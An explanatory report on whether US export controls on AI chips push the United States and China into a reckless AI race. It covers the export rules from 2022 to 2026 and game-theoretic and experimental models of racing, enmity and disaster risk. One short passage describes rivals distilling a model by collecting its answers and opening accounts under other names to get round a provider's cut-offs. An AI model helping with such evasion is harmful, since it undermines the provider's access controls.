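# Racing dynamics when a state seeks to deny rivals access to advanced AI

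## What it means to deny a rival advanced AI

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to the chips on which companies build advanced artificial intelligence. Export controls are legal limits on selling specified goods, software or services to named countries or users. Officials under two presidents have given staying ahead of China as a reason. Critics say the policy makes both countries race, China to catch up and the United States to keep its lead, and that racing makes them less careful about whether their systems are safe.

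Denial is any policy meant to keep a rival from acquiring advanced AI or the inputs it needs. The leader is the state with the more advanced AI, and the trailing state is its rival. The question, which extends beyond these two countries, is whether denial makes the trailing state, the leader or both develop AI faster and less carefully than they otherwise would. It is hard to judge what they would otherwise do, because two rivals with equal access to chips may also race.

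### What a leader can withhold

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, often over months, and each use of the model takes more. The processing power needed for both is called compute. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A leading state can therefore try to deny a rival the chips, the machines that make them, time on chips that somebody else owns, the weights, or the model's answers.

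Chips are the most direct target. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, sets performance limits and requires a licence to sell China any chip that exceeds them. This requirement is closer to a ban when the Bureau applies a "presumption of denial", refusing by default, than when it reviews sales "case-by-case". The Bureau mainly measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, about the same as the H100 and H200 chips designed by the American company Nvidia. The licence requirement also covers sales to companies headquartered in China for use in other countries. The limits apply to foreign-made chips too,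 such as the H200, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes, because the Bureau claims authority over foreign products that depend on American technology.

A trailing state that cannot buy chips will try to make them, so the leader may withhold chipmaking tools too. These controls take years to work because the rival keeps the chips it already has, and they require allies' cooperation because Japanese and Dutch companies make some of the essential machines. The US Bureau of Industry and Security also requires foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, to presume that any advanced logic chip they are asked to make is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer is on a trusted list or the foundry can show otherwise.

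Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best AI chips could apparently still rent time on them in Southeast Asia. As the chip controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the seller ships nothing to the customer, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

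In November 2026 the Bureau restricted this trade. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is the output of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which credits the figure to the news site TechCrunch. The limit is low, since companies train frontier models, the most capable at a given time, on tens of thousands of chips or more. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites that function as one, or by taking on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. The Bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, which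 shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

US export law now does very little to keep model weights from rivals. The Bureau created a control on the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The remaining barriers are mostly developers' own secrecy and security against theft, and a developer removes these when it publishes its weights for anyone to download.

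A rival may not need a model's weights if it can query the model enough and keep the answers. Training a weaker model on those answers, which is called distillation, gives it part of the stronger model's ability. The company that runs the stronger model can refuse accounts to users in a given country and cut off customers who seem to be collecting answers for this purpose, but a determined customer can open accounts under other names.

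### US policy from 2022 to 2026

The United States stated its aim before it issued the rules. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, delivered on 16 September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser named computing, including AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade (Sullivan, 2022). He said the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Earlier governments had used a sliding scale and had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead.

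Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security released the first chip rule. It restricted China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to develop and produce them, according to a legal summary on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish bulletins. The Bureau tightened the rule on 17 October 2023. The original test depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with its neighbours, so a chip with slow links could avoid the restrictions and keep its full processing power. The new test used performance density, the computing power packed into a given area of chip, and the Bureau extended licensing to more than 40 countries to catch goods sent to China through third parties, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The Bureau also added controls on tools for making certain chips below 16 nanometres, apparently to match Japanese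 and Dutch restrictions. The Bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* gave China's military modernisation as the reason for the changes. In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, the Bureau announced a further package on 2 December 2024 to limit China's capacity to make advanced chips for weapons and AI.

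In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Bureau issued its most ambitious measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, on terms that depended on the destination's sensitivity, the amount of compute and the security the buyer promised, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write another. The new rule took eighteen months to appear.

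Meanwhile, the United States loosened its controls on sales to China itself. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to a later summary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January 2026. It moved chips below 21,000 total processing performance (TPP) and a set memory speed from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The conditions are strict as written. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers, sales to China may not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.

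The officials' reasoning had changed with the rule. They still spoke of maintaining American technological superiority, but the rule's conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", which is a much weaker goal than the largest possible lead. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, added the commercial argument that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing then held back large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China and gave no reason. It never had permission to ship its newer Blackwell chips there, according to The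 Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

The new rule on rented compute had become public the day before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) limits remote access and requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau considers likely places for diversion. Chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this licence requirement if the exporter reports the sale. The Bureau also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November. (An executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".)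 As an interim final rule, it already binds companies while the Bureau takes comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Officials maintain that the older rules already covered some of this business, a claim that Morrison Foerster call contestable. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures within a day, in a statement carried in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

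The stated purpose has varied among keeping chips from China's armed forces, holding the largest possible lead, and selling China older chips while staying ahead. These goals differ because a government could in principle keep AI out of a rival's weapons even if the rival's civilian companies caught up, but a policy of keeping a lead would then have failed.

Trump has made the bluntest case for keeping the American lead in AI. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. When a reporter asked Trump about this the next day, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

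### The vocabulary of a race

A race is a contest in which each side adjusts its pace to the other's because finishing first is worth a great deal. The gap, or lead, is how far the trailing state is behind, usually measured in months. If the gap is six months, the trailing state can do today what the leader could do six months ago. Denial is an attempt to widen the gap, or keep it from closing, by slowing the rival. A leader can also widen the gap by speeding up, which may affect safety differently.

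Trump's phrase is a rough version of what writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough for one state to dominate the others. Nobody knows whether AI will give any state such an advantage, but the belief that it will is enough to drive a race, because a state that expects the winner to dominate sees little value in coming second.

Amodei's appeal concerned the safety-performance trade-off, the choice between a faster or more capable system and one less likely to cause a disaster. While a developer spends months testing a system, a rival can catch up. Some safety work avoids the trade-off because it also makes a product more reliable and so more useful, but where the trade-off exists, a race pushes developers to accept more risk in exchange for performance.

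Some possible AI accidents would be shared disasters, meaning accidents or losses of control that harm all the rivals, whoever caused them. If states feared only shared disasters, each would want the other to be careful and neither would gain much by cutting corners. But states also fear a rival's victory. Enmity is how bad a state thinks it is for the rival to win, on a scale where 0 is no loss and 1 is as bad as a shared disaster. Suppose that a state's enmity is 0.5 and that it would see no loss in winning safely itself. It would then be indifferent between certain victory for the rival and a gamble with equal chances of a shared disaster and its own safe victory. At an enmity of 0.1, it would refuse any such gamble with more than a 10% chance of disaster.

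### Two opposed claims about denial

Defenders of denial argue that it lowers the danger. A rival that knows it is far behind has little to gain from racing recklessly, so it gives up or settles for building useful products at its own pace. With nobody close behind, the leader can hold a system back for testing, or stop when something goes wrong, without losing its lead. Fewer states also have frontier systems, so a disaster could start in fewer places. Trump made a version of this argument in September 2026, when he said that winning would help to deal with AI's risks.

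Opponents think the same policy raises the danger. A government that is cut off may see the controls as a plan to keep it down permanently and become more hostile. It then invests heavily in its own chips and treats AI as a matter of survival. Because it has fewer resources, it cannot catch up in the ordinary way, so it gambles by skipping tests, releasing early, or trying to steal from or sabotage the leader. The leader may not use its lead to be more cautious, either. It may refuse to slow down for fear of losing the lead, which was the reason Trump gave when the reporter put Amodei's proposal to him.

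The disagreement covers several questions, and evidence on one does not settle the others. Denial might fail to widen the gap, which would undercut the defenders' argument, yet still cause the resentment that worries opponents. It might widen the gap without persuading the trailing state that it has lost. And a leader with a comfortable margin might use it to improve safety or might just keep the advantage.

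A trailing state with fewer chips may reach a dangerous level of capability two years later than it otherwise would have, but with less testing. Opponents of denial would be right that the state had become less careful, and defenders would be right that it had slowed down. The effect on the total danger would depend on how people used the two years. It also depends heavily on how the trailing state rates its own prospects. A government that sees no chance of catching up has no reason to gamble on it, but one that puts the chance at one in ten, and thinks losing almost as bad as a shared disaster, may take the risk.

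## Whether a small chance of catching up makes recklessness pay

A trailing state that works carefully can expect to lose. If it thinks losing is almost as bad as a shared disaster, a large risk of disaster may be worth taking for even a small chance of catching up. An ice hockey team that is a goal down in the last minute reasons the same way when it swaps its goalkeeper for an extra attacker. The other side becomes more likely to score, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. On this argument, denial is most dangerous when it sets the rival far back, because a state with no prospect of winning by careful work has little reason to be careful.

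Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers applied the argument to China in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They wrote that countries that thought themselves slightly behind had historically taken the greatest risks to catch up in technology races. America's lead, though a strategic advantage, could therefore make an AI catastrophe more likely. A year later, in *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel nevertheless urged the United States to widen its lead as far as it could, because he thought near-equality with an uncooperative China would probably set off a race to the bottom. The two positions are compatible if a rival that is slightly behind takes more risks than one that is far behind. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds roughly this pattern in a formal model, but only for very hostile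 rivals.

Some writers think the leader would be tempted too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible governments to cut corners. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warned in 2025 that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. They also suggest that weaker states that are losing ground might be tempted to let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They do not think China is racing towards superintelligence yet, but they worry that it may feel compelled to if Americans keep describing the contest as a race.

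### A simple calculation

The following calculation illustrates how small a chance of catching up would be enough to make recklessness worthwhile. It does not come from a published model. The variable e is the trailing state's enmity.

Let a safe victory be worth 0 to the trailing state, losing −e, and a shared disaster −1. Careful work wins with probability p₀ and causes a disaster with probability d₀. Careless work wins with probability p₁ and causes a disaster with probability d₁. In all other cases the rival wins. The expected value of careful work is then

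−e(1 − p₀ − d₀) − d₀ = −e + e·p₀ − (1 − e)·d₀

and the value of careless work is the same with p₁ and d₁ in place of p₀ and d₀. Carelessness pays when its value is higher, which happens when

**e(p₁ − p₀) > (1 − e)(d₁ − d₀)**

The left side is the benefit of turning some defeats into victories, each of which spares the state a loss of e. The right side is the harm from turning some defeats into disasters, each of which adds a loss of only 1 − e because the state would have lost e anyway.

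The state will therefore accept up to e/(1 − e) percentage points of added disaster risk for each percentage point that carelessness adds to its chance of winning, where e is its enmity. At an enmity of 0.9 this ratio is 9, so the state will accept up to 18 points of added risk for a 2-point gain in its chance of winning. For the same gain, it will accept up to 2 points at an enmity of 0.5 and less than 1 point at 0.3.

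The small-chance argument is correct for a state that thinks losing is nearly as bad as disaster, but weak for other states. An enmity of 0.9 is extreme if the disaster is human extinction. A government with that view would be indifferent between the rival's certain victory and a gamble with a 90% chance of killing everyone. But if officials imagine the disaster as a serious accident from which their country would recover, they could easily think defeat is almost as bad. The same government might therefore have a much higher enmity when it thinks about a large cyber accident than when it thinks about extinction.

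Whether a state would accept the double-digit risk that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had in mind also depends on how much taking it would raise the state's chance of winning. Suppose carelessness adds 10 percentage points to the risk of disaster. Any state with an enmity above 0.2 will accept that if carelessness also adds 40 points to its chance of winning, but if it adds only 2 points, the state needs an enmity above 0.83.

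A state's incentive to be careless depends on how much carelessness raises its chance of winning, not on its total chance. A state with a 10% chance of winning whether or not it tests its systems has no reason to skip the tests, while a state whose chance rises from 1% to 4% if it skips them has some reason to do so, although its prospects are worse. Arguments about whether China "can still catch up" are mostly about its total chance, so they don't establish whether it has a reason to be careless.

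Carelessness may not gain a state much. Safety work takes money and time, but it is a small part of what determines who leads in AI. A state that is a year behind and saves two months by not testing is still ten months behind. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the effect of safety work on America's position is so small that it doesn't matter and could be either positive or negative. If this were also true of the trailing state, p₁ − p₀ would be close to zero and the temptation to be reckless would mostly disappear.

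But the trailing state can be careless in ways other than cutting its safety budget. It can put unreliable systems in charge of its AI research in the hope of speeding it up, or give them military tasks before anyone understands how they behave. These gambles might gain it much more than two months, or they might fail, and nobody has good estimates of either probability. A government's choice will depend on what its officials believe the probabilities are.

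### How denial changes the calculation

Denial can change the chances of winning by careful work and by careless work, as well as the state's enmity. The table below works through invented cases in which carelessness adds 10 percentage points to the risk of disaster.

| Case | Enmity | Chance of winning, careful | Chance of winning, careless | Points gained | Points needed | Better choice for the trailing state |
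|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denial | 0.5 | 30% | 36% | 6 | 10 | Careful |
| Denial makes both routes nearly hopeless | 0.5 | 1% | 3% | 2 | 10 | Careful |
| Denial mainly closes the careful route | 0.5 | 5% | 20% | 15 | 10 | Careless |
| Denial fails to slow the rival but angers it | 0.7 | 30% | 36% | 6 | 4.3 | Careless |
| Both routes nearly hopeless, rival very hostile | 0.9 | 1% | 3% | 2 | 1.1 | Careless |

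Defenders of denial have the second case in mind. If denial left the rival no chance of winning, the rival would gain nothing from carelessness, and no level of enmity below 1 would make carelessness worthwhile.

In the third case, the rival's total chance of winning has also fallen by either route, but the careless route now offers a much better chance than the careful one. Denial has made the rival weaker and more reckless. The small-chance argument is most convincing here, but it depends on the leader having blocked the careful route much more thoroughly than the careless one.

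It is unclear whether chip controls block the careful route to catching up, the reckless one, or both. Training a large model takes a great deal of compute however careless the developer is, which suggests that the controls hinder both. But testing a model uses chips and staff that could be training the next one, and this is a greater burden for a developer with few chips. A state can also avoid much of the training by stealing a model's weights. A leader that restricts chips but protects its weights badly could therefore push its rival from the careful route towards the reckless one. A leader that fears this should guard against theft at least as seriously as it restricts chip sales.

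As the last two cases show, a policy that angers the rival but hardly slows it can make carelessness worthwhile without changing either side's prospects in the race. Where denial works very well but leaves the rival some chance, a large enough rise in enmity cancels the benefit. With 2 points to gain and 10 points of added risk, e has to rise above 0.83. The calculation does not show whether export controls have actually raised enmity in Beijing, which is an empirical question.

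The table keeps the added risk of disaster fixed, which may make denial look worse than it is. A state without the best chips builds weaker systems, which can probably do less damage when they go wrong. If denial cut both the gain from carelessness and the added risk to a tenth, their ratio would stay the same, and so would the state's choice. But if the state chose to be careless, its carelessness would add only a tenth as much danger.

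*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly separates speed from danger, in a model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom once AGI arrives depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off for reaching AGI. The model covers firms rather than governments, and its results concern changes to every firm's resources, whereas denial takes resources from one side. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a rival with less compute will be more careful.

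### What the state believes about the danger

These probabilities are officials' beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose careless work adds 10 points to the risk of disaster but the government thinks it adds 5. At an enmity of 0.5, the government will gamble for any gain above 5 points, when it should require more than 10. A well-informed government would do the same only if its enmity were 0.67. Halving the perceived danger has the same effect as doubling e/(1 − e), so a state that underestimates the risks can be as reckless as a much more hostile one that understands them.

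The trailing state's belief that the leader may cause a disaster has the same effect. The calculation so far assumes that if the trailing state loses, the leader wins and no disaster follows. If the trailing state instead puts the probability of the leader then causing a disaster at q, its expected harm from losing rises from e to e + q(1 − e). For a state with an enmity of 0.3, a 2-point gain justified less than 1 point of added risk. If that state thinks there is a 20% chance of the leader causing a disaster, its effective enmity is 0.44 and it will accept about 1.6 points for the same gain. If it puts the chance at 50%, it will accept about 3.7.

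A state can race recklessly without being hostile to its rival. If it would not mind the rival winning safely, but thinks the rival's victory has an even chance of ending in disaster, it will behave as if its enmity were 0.5. Its gamble may even be sensible if it is right about the leader. But both sides can believe this about each other. Drexel considers China's safety culture the greatest source of catastrophic risk from AI, and concludes that beating China may do more good than negotiating over safety. A Chinese official who thought the same about American companies could reach the same conclusion about America. If both were right, both would be careless, and neither should trust its own low estimate of the danger.

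This gives the leader some influence over the rival's choice, independent of chips. If the leader is visibly careful and the rival believes that the care is real, q falls and the rival has less reason to gamble.

### Equal rivals are tempted too

The calculation concerns a state that is behind, but a race can make carelessness attractive even when the states are level. This matters for judging denial, because without it a rival may keep up and still cut corners.

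*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between identical players. Each can develop AI safely at a speed of 1 or unsafely at a higher speed s. The fastest player wins a large prize, and players who finish together share it. An unsafe player may suffer a setback in which it loses everything it has earned. The paper uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that have earned more, to work out which behaviour would spread.

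In a short race for a very large prize, everyone does better if everyone is safe whenever the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, where s is an unsafe player's speed relative to a safe one. But safe behaviour spreads only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, the race is unsafe even though all the players would prefer a safe one. The thresholds differ because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, while two unsafe players have to share it just as two safe players do, so each player is tempted to be the only unsafe one.

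The length of the race also changed the result. With a 60% risk of a setback, unsafe play took over in short races, but safe play took over in long ones, where the returns earned along the way were worth more than the final prize. A government that expects years of useful products from AI should therefore be less tempted to cut corners than one that expects a single winner soon. A leader that describes AI as a contest with one winner may increase its rival's temptation, by giving it reason to think that the race is short and only the final prize matters.

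### An experiment on falling behind

The best direct evidence on whether people take more risks when they are behind in an AI race is an online experiment based on this kind of model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants from the research recruitment site Prolific. Each played a company competing with the other to develop a technology. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

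In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move took a player forward by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. An Unsafe move also earned more in that round, with 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a Safe move. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each additional round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further then received 100 units, or both players split the prize if they tied.

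Playing Unsafe carried a private risk of a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned. A player who chose Unsafe in every round faced the maximum chance of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and a player who did so in half the rounds faced half that chance. But only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was going to lose anyway risked no setback by playing Unsafe. Part of the small-chance argument was therefore built into the rules of the game.

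Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found practically no difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate set of gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not. They added the 10% group after seeing that people were behaving differently from their original model. According to their statistical tables, that group played Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, although a figure caption gives the opposite result.

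The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that players copied their opponents. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient for an opponent's Unsafe move in the previous round was 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just played Safe and was in an average position, such a move would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%.

The evidence on position, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. The coefficient was −0.296 for each step that a player was ahead, so being one step further behind would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 57%. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048). Without each player's first move, the coefficient was −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113).

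The estimate of −0.296 also applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe. The researchers let the effect of position depend on the player's own last move, and if that move was Unsafe, the effect rose by 0.466 to +0.170. Players who had just played Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe as they fell behind, but those who had just played Unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to continue when they were ahead. A simpler analysis that averaged over these situations found slightly more Unsafe play among players who were ahead, but the effect was not significant.

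The likely explanation is that people got ahead by playing Unsafe. Winners had made more Unsafe moves on average than losers, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the effect of the habits that put the player there. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting the coefficients as causal effects, because every move depends on the whole history of the game.

If the two main estimates are right, one Unsafe move by an opponent had about as much effect as being two steps further behind. A Safe player takes four rounds to fall that far behind an Unsafe one, in a game that should last nine rounds on average. The experiment is therefore better evidence that carelessness spreads between rivals than that being behind causes it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the corresponding argument about states. It takes racing to involve giving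 up some safety for a competitive advantage, and argues that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. This suggests that the conduct of a leader considering denial could affect its rival's caution more than the exact size of its lead does.

This evidence is limited. In the researchers' preregistered regression, the estimates for the opponent's move and for position pointed in the same directions but fell slightly short of significance (p = 0.057 and p = 0.064). The experiment also included nothing resembling denial. Players fell behind because of their own and their opponents' moves, and nobody held them back from outside or gave them a reason for resentment.

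In the experiment, a setback also took earnings only from the careless player, whereas a shared disaster would hurt both sides. This difference could bias the result in either direction, because people might be more careful if they could ruin someone else, or less careful if they did not bear all the harm themselves. Finally, the participants were individuals playing for small sums over a few minutes. A government has advisers, factions and years to think, which may make it more cautious, but its leaders may also be defending their careers or their hold on power.

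### Earlier studies of contests

According to Fernández Domingos and Han's summary of other researchers' work on contests unrelated to AI, people often take greater risks when doing so improves their relative performance, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the reward. The last two conditions resemble the position of a trailing state that expects the winner in AI to dominate.

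But the effect depends on the contest. In *Risk-taking tournaments* (2010), Petra Nieken and Dirk Sliwka had pairs of people choose between a safe and a risky strategy, sometimes with one starting ahead. Risk-taking depended on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' gambles tended to succeed or fail together. If they do, the leader can protect its position by copying the follower's gamble, since both will then gain or lose similar amounts. Rival AI developers use similar methods, so a reckless shortcut that works for one may well work for the other, and a leader that sees its rival trying one may try it too.

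In *Interim rank, risk taking, and performance in dynamic tournaments* (2012), Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero report a pattern among professional weightlifters that contradicts the simplest version of the small-chance argument. Weightlifters must announce the weight they will attempt before each lift, so Genakos and Pagliero could measure how much risk they chose separately from how well they performed. Lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk. Those far down the ranking took less, although they had the least to lose.

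The inequality explains this better than the idea that desperate competitors will try anything. A heavier lift could win a medal for someone in fourth place but would do little for someone near the bottom, so the second lifter gained almost nothing by gambling. If governments behave the same way, a leader has more to fear from a rival just behind than from one with no realistic hope of catching up. The comparison is obviously weak in one respect, because a weightlifter who attempts too much and fails doesn't harm the other competitors.

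## How the size of the lead changes the danger

In some formal models of races for dangerous technology, a wide lead is safer than a close contest because the leader has time to be careful, but in another it can be more dangerous because the trailing state gambles. The value of denial therefore depends on which assumptions fit AI.

### When a wide lead makes the winner careful

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the simplest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't matter, because the losers never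 run their systems.

A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is enmity on the scale used so far.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the follower must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can then expect at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as (1 − e)s is at least as large as s − Δ, which is true when s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower:

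**s = Δ/e if Δ is less than e, and s = 1 otherwise**

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster. The follower could win by dropping its own safety just below 0.2, but that win would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it, and the leader's victory is already worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The risk falls to 20% if the lead doubles to 0.4, and disappears at a lead of 0.5 or more. If the teams are level, each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so they undercut each other until neither takes any precautions.

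This supports the defenders of denial, but denial can backfire if it raises enmity as well as the lead, because the winner's safety depends on the lead divided by enmity. If denial widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the winner's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.33.

The race in the model is also safer with fewer contenders. If enmity is at its maximum, each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and every team knows all the capabilities, the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Denial that removed a contender would make this race safer, whatever it did to the gap between the others.

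### When the trailing state can gamble

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. There seems to be no later published version, so it has probably never been peer reviewed by a journal.

In the model, two states race to deploy a technology that would give one of them a decisive strategic advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, the states see each other's levels and decide at the same time whether to wait or deploy. A state below level 3 then has a fixed chance of moving up a level before the next period. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it with no risk of disaster or failure.

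A state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. Stafford and colleagues call these full and partial implementation. Full implementation causes a disaster with probability δ0, and partial implementation with a smaller probability δ1. A state at level 1 has no safer version, so it must choose full implementation or wait.

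An attempt can also have no effect, in which case the race continues. An attempt with a version at capability level 1 has no effect with probability σ1 and ends the race, in victory or disaster, with probability 1 − σ1. If both states deploy, the more capable version gets the first chance to end the race, and a coin toss decides the order if the two versions are equally capable. Victory, defeat and disaster are worth 0, −e and −1, as in the earlier calculation.

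Stafford and colleagues compared a gap, in which the leader is at level 2 and the trailing state at level 1, with a tie at level 2. When the model had several equilibria, they used the one with the lowest risk of disaster, so their results assume that rivals coordinate on the safest one.

Their Proposition 2 applies when partial deployment is safe enough, full deployment carries a middling risk, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. There is then a threshold τ, higher than 2δ1, such that:

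- if e(1 − σ1) > τ, the gap is riskier than the tie;
- if 2δ1 < e(1 − σ1) ≤ τ, the tie is riskier than the gap;
- if e(1 − σ1) ≤ 2δ1, neither carries any risk of disaster.

A gap between rivals is more dangerous than a tie when they are very hostile and even the weaker technology has a good chance of settling the race. With less hostility or a less effective technology, a tie is more dangerous. When the product of hostility and effectiveness is very low, both states wait until one of them has mastered the technology.

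The lower threshold follows from the choice two tied states face. If both wait, each has an even chance of mastering the technology first, so each expects to lose e/2. A partial deployment has a probability of 1 − σ1 of ending the race and sparing the state that expected loss, but it adds a risk δ1 of disaster. Deploying is better than waiting when (1 − σ1)e/2 > δ1, or equivalently e(1 − σ1) > 2δ1.

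A trailing state that will almost surely lose if it waits has more to save, nearly all of e, but it can deploy only at the higher risk δ0. It gambles when e(1 − σ1) exceeds roughly δ0, which is another form of the earlier inequality for careless work. The exact threshold differs slightly because the trailing state might catch up while it waits and because the leader might cause a disaster.

The table below applies the model's rules to values from one of the paper's charts. Full deployment carries an 11% risk of disaster and partial deployment a 1% risk. An attempt at level 2 has no effect 75% of the time, and each state has a 1% chance per period of moving up a level. The resulting disaster risks are not in the paper.

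| Enmity | Chance that the trailing state's attempt succeeds | What the trailing state does | Disaster risk with a gap | Disaster risk in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3% | Deploys | 41% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | Waits | 8% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 3% | Waits | 7% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 3% | Waits | 0% | 0% |

A very hostile state with a 3% chance of winning gambles, even though its attempt is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to succeed. If its chance falls to 0.5%, it waits. If it catches up with the leader, it becomes more careful because it can deploy equally powerful technology at a 1% risk of disaster instead of 11%. The state to worry about is therefore one that is too far behind to win safely but close enough that a gamble could work.

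In this example, one of the leader's two possible errors is much worse than the other. Where the trailing state gambles, a gap is about six times as dangerous as a tie. In the middle two rows, the tie is riskier, as follows from the proposition, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The difference is this small because knowledge grows slowly and some state usually makes a successful partial deployment long before any state catches up, so the number of states at level 2 hardly matters. Other values would give a larger difference.

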